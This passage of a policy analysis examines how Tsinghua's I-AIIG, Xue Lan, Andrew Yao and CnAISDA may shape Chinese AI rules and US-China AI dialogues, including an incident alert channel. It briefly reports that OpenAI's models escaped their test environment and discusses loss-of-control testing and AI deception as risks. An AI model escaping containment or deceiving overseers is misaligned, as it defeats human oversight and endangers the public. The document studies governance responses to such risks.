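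That does not prove the committee's influence. The measures name a science law and two general documents on research ethics as their basis and leave out the 2021 norms, as does the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Those general documents may have been the immediate source. Geopolitechs also finds the review criteria broadly similar to the OECD's principles, so a common foreign model could explain part of the match. The committee's influence is still most likely at this step, although the clause became weaker. The norms gave people a right to shut a system down at any time, whereas under the measures reviewers are to consider whether users can intervene.

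China has continued to issue voluntary guidance alongside the measures. In May 2026 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body, published guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes them as a reference for companies, regulators and testing bodies, covering subjects including personal information, automated decisions and content labelling. These subjects overlap with the norms only in a general way, which is not evidence that the committee influenced the guidelines.

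### I-AIIG's own research

I-AIIG provides policy analysis to the state. Elmgren and Guest found in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) that its researchers often write about China's own AI rules and lessons from governance abroad, and sometimes about how to promote the AI industry. Until September 2023, the institute also published a newsletter summarising foreign think tank reports. Singer and colleagues add that the institute has made recommendations for domestic governance, but do not show that any of them shaped a rule.

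Analysis of foreign rules can influence Chinese ones. While the CAC was consulting on recommendation algorithms, one expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The Chinese regulation then created a registry in which companies describe their algorithms. Sheehan treats New York as only a possible source, because a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry in 2016. An I-AIIG paper on the European Union's AI Act could reach Chinese drafters in the same way, though that would be just as hard to prove.

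Some of the institute's recent work is about adoption, in keeping with Xue's view that institutions decide whether a technology spreads. Liang Zheng, the vice dean, has introduced a series of studies on how China uses AI in education, finance, government services and transport. The most ambitious project is the World AI Capacity Index, which Xue presented as a consultation draft at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) explains that the index covers 92 countries and defines capacity as the ability to turn computing power, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. It has six dimensions:

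- knowledge creation
- technology diffusion
- value generation
- strategic governance
- regulatory capacity
- adaptive learning

Xue's team found large gaps between countries. AI development is outpacing governance in many of them, and regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are unevenly spread. The report recommends more compatible rules and more sharing of capacity, as Xue does in his essays.

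The index has the usual problem of combining unlike things. If all six dimensions counted equally, a country that scored 80 on the first three and 40 on the last three would average 60, and so would a country that scored 60 on everything. Readers need the separate scores to see that the first may be building powerful systems it cannot regulate. The finding that development outpaces governance also depends on how the team scaled its measures, since there is no natural unit for comparing research output with regulators. The index covers 92 countries, fewer than half the members of the United Nations. The missing countries are probably those with the poorest data, and they may need help most. A high score for regulatory capacity also does not prove that a regulator could stop a dangerous model. To show that, the index would have to predict how countries handle actual incidents.

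At the same forum, Zhu Xufeng launched the Agent Safety Governance Framework, which is closer to the risks Yao and Xue have warned about. It covers how to assess the capabilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), classify threats and choose policy responses. I-AIIG did not produce the framework. Zhu heads a different Tsinghua centre, the Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance, and the university's School of Public Policy and Management.

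### What the access is worth

Outsiders sometimes change Chinese AI rules. In September 2020 a magazine exposé, drawing on years of work by sociologists, described delivery riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The regulation on recommendation algorithms later included an article protecting such workers, although the subject had no clear connection to the CAC's main concerns. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the exposé and the public outcry were the reason. The evidence of outside influence is weaker for the clause on human control. There is a matching text, but the idea is less distinctive than protecting delivery workers, and no witness has connected the text to the clause.

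Xue and Yao should find it easier than most outsiders to influence policy. Sheehan observes that academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives dominate the American debate. Singer and colleagues go further, writing that a recent speech by Xi suggests that the group behind CnAISDA, which includes Xue, Yao and Fu Ying, "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership". They also cite the official account of an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's leadership body. The account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Two months earlier, CnAISDA's launch document had called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe.

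The timing is consistent with Tsinghua's influence, but the shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than it appears. The Third Plenum had already used "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosafety, so these are standard terms in Chinese emergency planning. Officials could have applied them to AI without reading anything from Tsinghua. The evidence supports saying that the advice "may be influencing" Chinese AI rules, but not much more.

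One reason to doubt that the advice has much influence is that the rules may follow the leadership's priorities. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China sees its technological position and its economy. If they are right, a tightening of the rules may reflect new confidence among the leaders more than any adviser's argument. The 2023 regulation on generative AI fits this account. The draft was restrictive, but the final version gave equal emphasis to development and safety, at a time when the government wanted to revive growth after the pandemic lockdowns.

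The controls that the state did tighten were mostly on content. The regulation on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's anger at Toutiao, a news app that let software choose the stories each reader saw. An October 2023 draft standard for generative AI required acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology and politics. Elmgren and Guest report that an early draft of a technical standard from TC260 also mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI and help with biological weapons. When the committee began turning the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft omitted those risks. This is only one case, but it suggests that Yao's concerns get into Chinese documents more easily when the documents are not binding.

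Advisers and officials may also agree because the state chose advisers who already shared its aims. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national ones. Xue's support for agile governance and wide adoption suits a government that wants growth, so its policies might look much the same without him. Cases where he wanted something inconvenient for the government, such as the licensing powers he and Yao called for in 2024, would be better evidence of his influence. By mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no substantive domestic safety policy, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models, that had come out of the group's international work.

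On this evidence, the committee probably supplied some of the language and structure of China's ethics rules. There is no comparable evidence that I-AIIG, as an institute, has changed a rule, or that anyone at Tsinghua has persuaded the state to make a real sacrifice for frontier AI safety.

### What would settle it

If the ministries released the membership of drafting groups and the dates of commissioned reports, researchers could answer much of the question. Interviews like Sheehan's could be nearly as useful. The strongest evidence would be a binding rule that Xue's committee or I-AIIG proposed first and that ministries initially resisted. A requirement to test models for loss of control before release would be a good example, because it would slow companies down and do nothing for content control.

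Under the 2026 measures, the industry and science ministries are to publish and update a list of AI projects that need the second expert review. Xue's committee advises the science ministry, so additions to the list could show whether the committee influences the rules. The 2025 draft already applied that review to highly autonomous systems and to systems that can sway public opinion. If the ministries add frontier models above a set level of dangerous capability, and an official or a drafter credits the committee, the case for influence will be much stronger. If most of the additions concern public opinion, content control will remain the better explanation.

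## Whether the international dialogues reduce risk or mainly represent China

Tsinghua's advice to ministries is mostly private, but the university publicises its meetings with foreigners. I-AIIG runs some of these meetings and sends people to others. It is connected to the dialogue series with the most detailed safety proposals only through individuals.

### The forum and the scientists' statements

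I-AIIG organises its own recurring conference for Chinese and foreign experts, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the 2023 forum had a session on the safety of advanced AI. Conferences like this mostly produce talks and contacts, which are hard to connect with any later decision.

IDAIS is smaller, and its participants sign joint statements. The scientists first met in Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the Beijing meeting, while the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute hosted the London one. I-AIIG takes part only through its people. Singer and colleagues report that Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI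 Industry Research, signed in London. Tsinghua's IIIS names both men in its account of that meeting but does not mention Xue.

The Oxford signatories called in general terms for coordinated global action on AI safety. The London statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full, is far more specific. Its signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of dangerous capability. A model that crossed a threshold would have to undergo testing before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. They asked for a legal compact to enforce this because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. For biology, they proposed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and access controls on the most dangerous tools.

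The signatories thought delays mattered most for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. They also wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data, but conceded that this would only slow its spread. Chinese companies are among the main publishers of open-weight models, and Fu Ying has defended open release abroad. Yao therefore signed on to measures that would be inconvenient for Chinese industry, which is hard to explain if the dialogue exists only to present China's position.

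### Fourteen rounds with Brookings

CISS and the Brookings Institution run a track 2 dialogue, in which experts who do not formally represent their governments discuss policy. CISS counts 14 rounds since October 2019, or about two a year. I-AIIG staff take part, and the two Tsinghua institutes share several people, including Fu, who leads CISS and is honorary chair of I-AIIG. But CISS convenes the dialogue on the Chinese side, so I-AIIG should not get credit for the whole series.

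Talks like these might reduce risk by teaching experts which words the other side uses differently and which proposals it would reject. The experts then brief their own officials, who can begin a negotiation without spending the first meetings on misunderstandings. A bad idea also does little harm if it fails in private. However, outsiders cannot check whether the briefings reached anyone with influence, and CISS publicises the number of rounds more than any result.

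In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, discussed his seven years in a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. He and the host, Ryan Hass, talked about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, also the two subjects of the London statement, and about the prospects for renewed talks between the governments. The overlap suggests that participants in the unofficial channels share a view of the most pressing dangers, but it is little evidence of whether either government got that view from them.

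### How China got a safety institute

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study, test or help reduce risks from advanced AI. Other countries followed, and the institutes formed a network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the network left China out at the start.

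Some Chinese scientists wanted China to join the network. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. A month later, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one that could join the network, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Singer and colleagues describe rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai competing to become that institute over the following months.

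CnAISDA, which launched in Paris in February 2025, avoided choosing between them. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch at an official side event of the AI Action Summit. I-AIIG names eight founding members. They include two universities, Tsinghua and Peking, and four research institutes: the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two belong to the industry ministry: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), a think tank, and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development). Unlike the other members, CCID has little record in AI and mostly supports industrial development. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help or represent development interests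 against the safety specialists.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network in practice. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at the university in 2025, and Yao, Xue and Fu were among the main people behind it. CnAISDA's tie to the government is less clear. Fu said it had government support but did not say which ministry provided it. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

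They also found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. The group's English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and says this suggests Beijing may not have settled on an approach.

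CnAISDA presented a document in Paris whose aims exceeded the organisation's resources. It called for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating, and for AI safety institutes to share good practice within a system centred on the United Nations. Such sharing would give foreign institutes a contact in China, which is useful even if CnAISDA produces no research of its own.

Chinese companies have also made safety promises under CnAISDA's name. Seventeen developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a slightly expanded version appeared under CnAISDA's name at the 2025 World AI Conference, with a little more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent. At that point, no Chinese signatory of the separate international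 commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too, so this failure is not specific to China, but it does show that companies can easily sign commitments without keeping them when nobody enforces them.

By July 2026 CnAISDA was paying more attention to technical matters. Its closed-door session in Shanghai that month included the talks on Tsinghua's benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also presented a "maturity model", a scale for judging how developed an organisation's safety capabilities are. Participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have. Science officials from foreign embassies attended.

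CnAISDA still does not appear to test models itself. I-AIIG credits the work at the session to teams from member institutions and names no model that CnAISDA has evaluated. But members including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy have run safety evaluations for years, some on political content and some on dangers such as chemical weapons, so the network could arrange a joint test with a foreign institute without building a laboratory. For now it promises to advance research on evaluation, and I-AIIG describes it as "Representing China" in exchanges with its counterparts.

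### The United Nations channel

I-AIIG has more direct control over its UN work. The United Nations University hub on ethical AI opened at the institute in April 2026 and was a partner in two of its events that summer.

The first was in Geneva on 6 July, alongside the opening of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. I-AIIG co-hosted it with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on global risks. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue* (2026) puts attendance at nearly 200. The speakers included a Chinese ambassador, Stuart Russell and Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xue proposed "safe zones", research areas such as AI safety where scientists could cooperate even if their governments were in dispute, and objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality.

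A safe zone would help if it let researchers share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour. It would also suit China, whose scientists have the most to gain from fewer restrictions. A government that fears sharing anything of military use will want to know what the zone covers. A test of whether a model can break into a power station is a safety tool, but an attacker could also use it to find out which models are good at it. Xue's proposal needs a list of what scientists may share, and I-AIIG's summary of his remarks does not include one.

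The second event was the institute's forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July. More than 300 people attended, and I-AIIG counted over 150,000 online views, its largest audience at the conference in four years. UN agencies supported the forum, and the head of the UN Development Programme gave the keynote on AI in poorer countries. Xue launched the World AI Capacity Index there. Panellists at a roundtable discussed how China could contribute to global governance, and all of them came from Tsinghua, Huawei or a state-owned vehicle-testing company.

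Most of this was about standards, development and access to technology, which are legitimate UN subjects that many countries care about more than AI models escaping human control. But no one from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, whose decisions affect frontier risk most, was listed as a speaker. This channel fits the description of representing China better than any of the others, and I-AIIG itself described the Geneva event as contributing "Chinese expertise" to global governance.

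### Two readings of the same meetings

Supporters of these dialogues point out that ideas have passed through them between political rivals. Chinese scientists signed warnings with Western colleagues, saw other countries set up safety institutes and then pressed for one at home. Singer and colleagues present CnAISDA as evidence that safety ideas can spread without a treaty, with each country adapting them to suit itself. Supporters also argue that the private talks prepare officials for negotiations that politics would otherwise make too difficult.

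Sceptics judge the channels by the obligations they create. CnAISDA brought China into discussions that had excluded it, but placed no new obligations on Chinese developers. Even Singer and colleagues, who think the scientists' fears are genuine, believe the government backed the network mainly to gain a part in global discussions. DigiChina likewise describes the network as a bid for a place in those discussions.

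The two readings partly describe different people's motives. Yao may be trying to prevent a catastrophe, while officials may support him because he gives China standing abroad. Whatever the motives, the dialogues reduce risk only if they change how people behave. A government can fund a dialogue for prestige and still learn something that prevents an accident.

### From private talks to official ones

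The official AI dialogue between China and the United States is the natural place to look for evidence of whether international dialogues reduce risk. Xi Jinping and President Trump agreed to start it when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed during those talks that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, and that chip export controls stayed off the agenda.

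Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The channel therefore seems to depend on political goodwill.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But on 24 November Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

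The official agenda resembles the unofficial one. The London signatories had asked the leading AI countries to share information about threats and to require tests before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing models before release. The agreement on military decisions addresses a similar subject to the CISS and Brookings talks.

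In October, after conversations with core participants in the unofficial (track 2) talks and others, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It set out three aims for the official November talks between the US and China. The governments should agree on what counts as a major risk, settle the rules for reporting incidents, and bring more countries into the discussion. So people from the unofficial talks were helping to shape public expectations of the official ones, at least on the Chinese side.

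It is harder to show that the dialogues caused the official talks. The London meeting took place only a month before the Beijing agreement, which left little time to influence a summit. The Brookings dialogue is a more likely influence because it had been running for more than six years. But an American treasury secretary proposed the alert system in a trade negotiation, and no official has publicly credited CISS, I-AIIG or CnAISDA. The governments also had their own reasons to act. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July, officials could have seen the need for a warning system without academics suggesting it.

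It seems most likely that the long dialogue made agreement easier but did not cause it. Officials who needed an agenda quickly would have found people in both capitals who had discussed one for years. The sceptics are right that this is a small achievement so far. Public statements do not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China gains diplomatically from that contrast whether or not Chinese models become safer.

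### What would decide between them

The alert channel is the clearest test of whether the dialogues reduce risk. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that a model has escaped its test environment. If Beijing tells Washington before the news leaks, and American laboratories check their own systems as a result, the governments will have reduced a risk. Some of the credit could go to Tsinghua's dialogues if negotiators from either side said that the reporting rules came from track 2 drafts, or if CISS and Brookings published papers that showed this. If a serious incident occurs and neither government uses the channel, years of meetings will have failed to help when help was most needed.

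CnAISDA could provide evidence without waiting for an accident. One of its members and a foreign safety institute could both test whether the same Chinese frontier model can help with cyberattacks, then publish what they found, including anything embarrassing. The evidence would be strongest if a developer delayed a release because of the findings. A test on an old or harmless model would prove much less, since both sides could take part without giving anything up.

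Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. The London signatories wanted such duties written into law. Abiri sees an American policy against these duties as an obstacle, so a failure to agree on them would not show that the Chinese participants were insincere. China could impose the duties on its own developers without waiting for the United States. If it did, and officials traced the rules to IDAIS or CnAISDA, it would be hard to argue that the dialogues mainly represent China abroad. The sceptics will have the better case if, in a few years, CnAISDA is still hosting sessions on evaluation and has neither tested a model nor delayed one.
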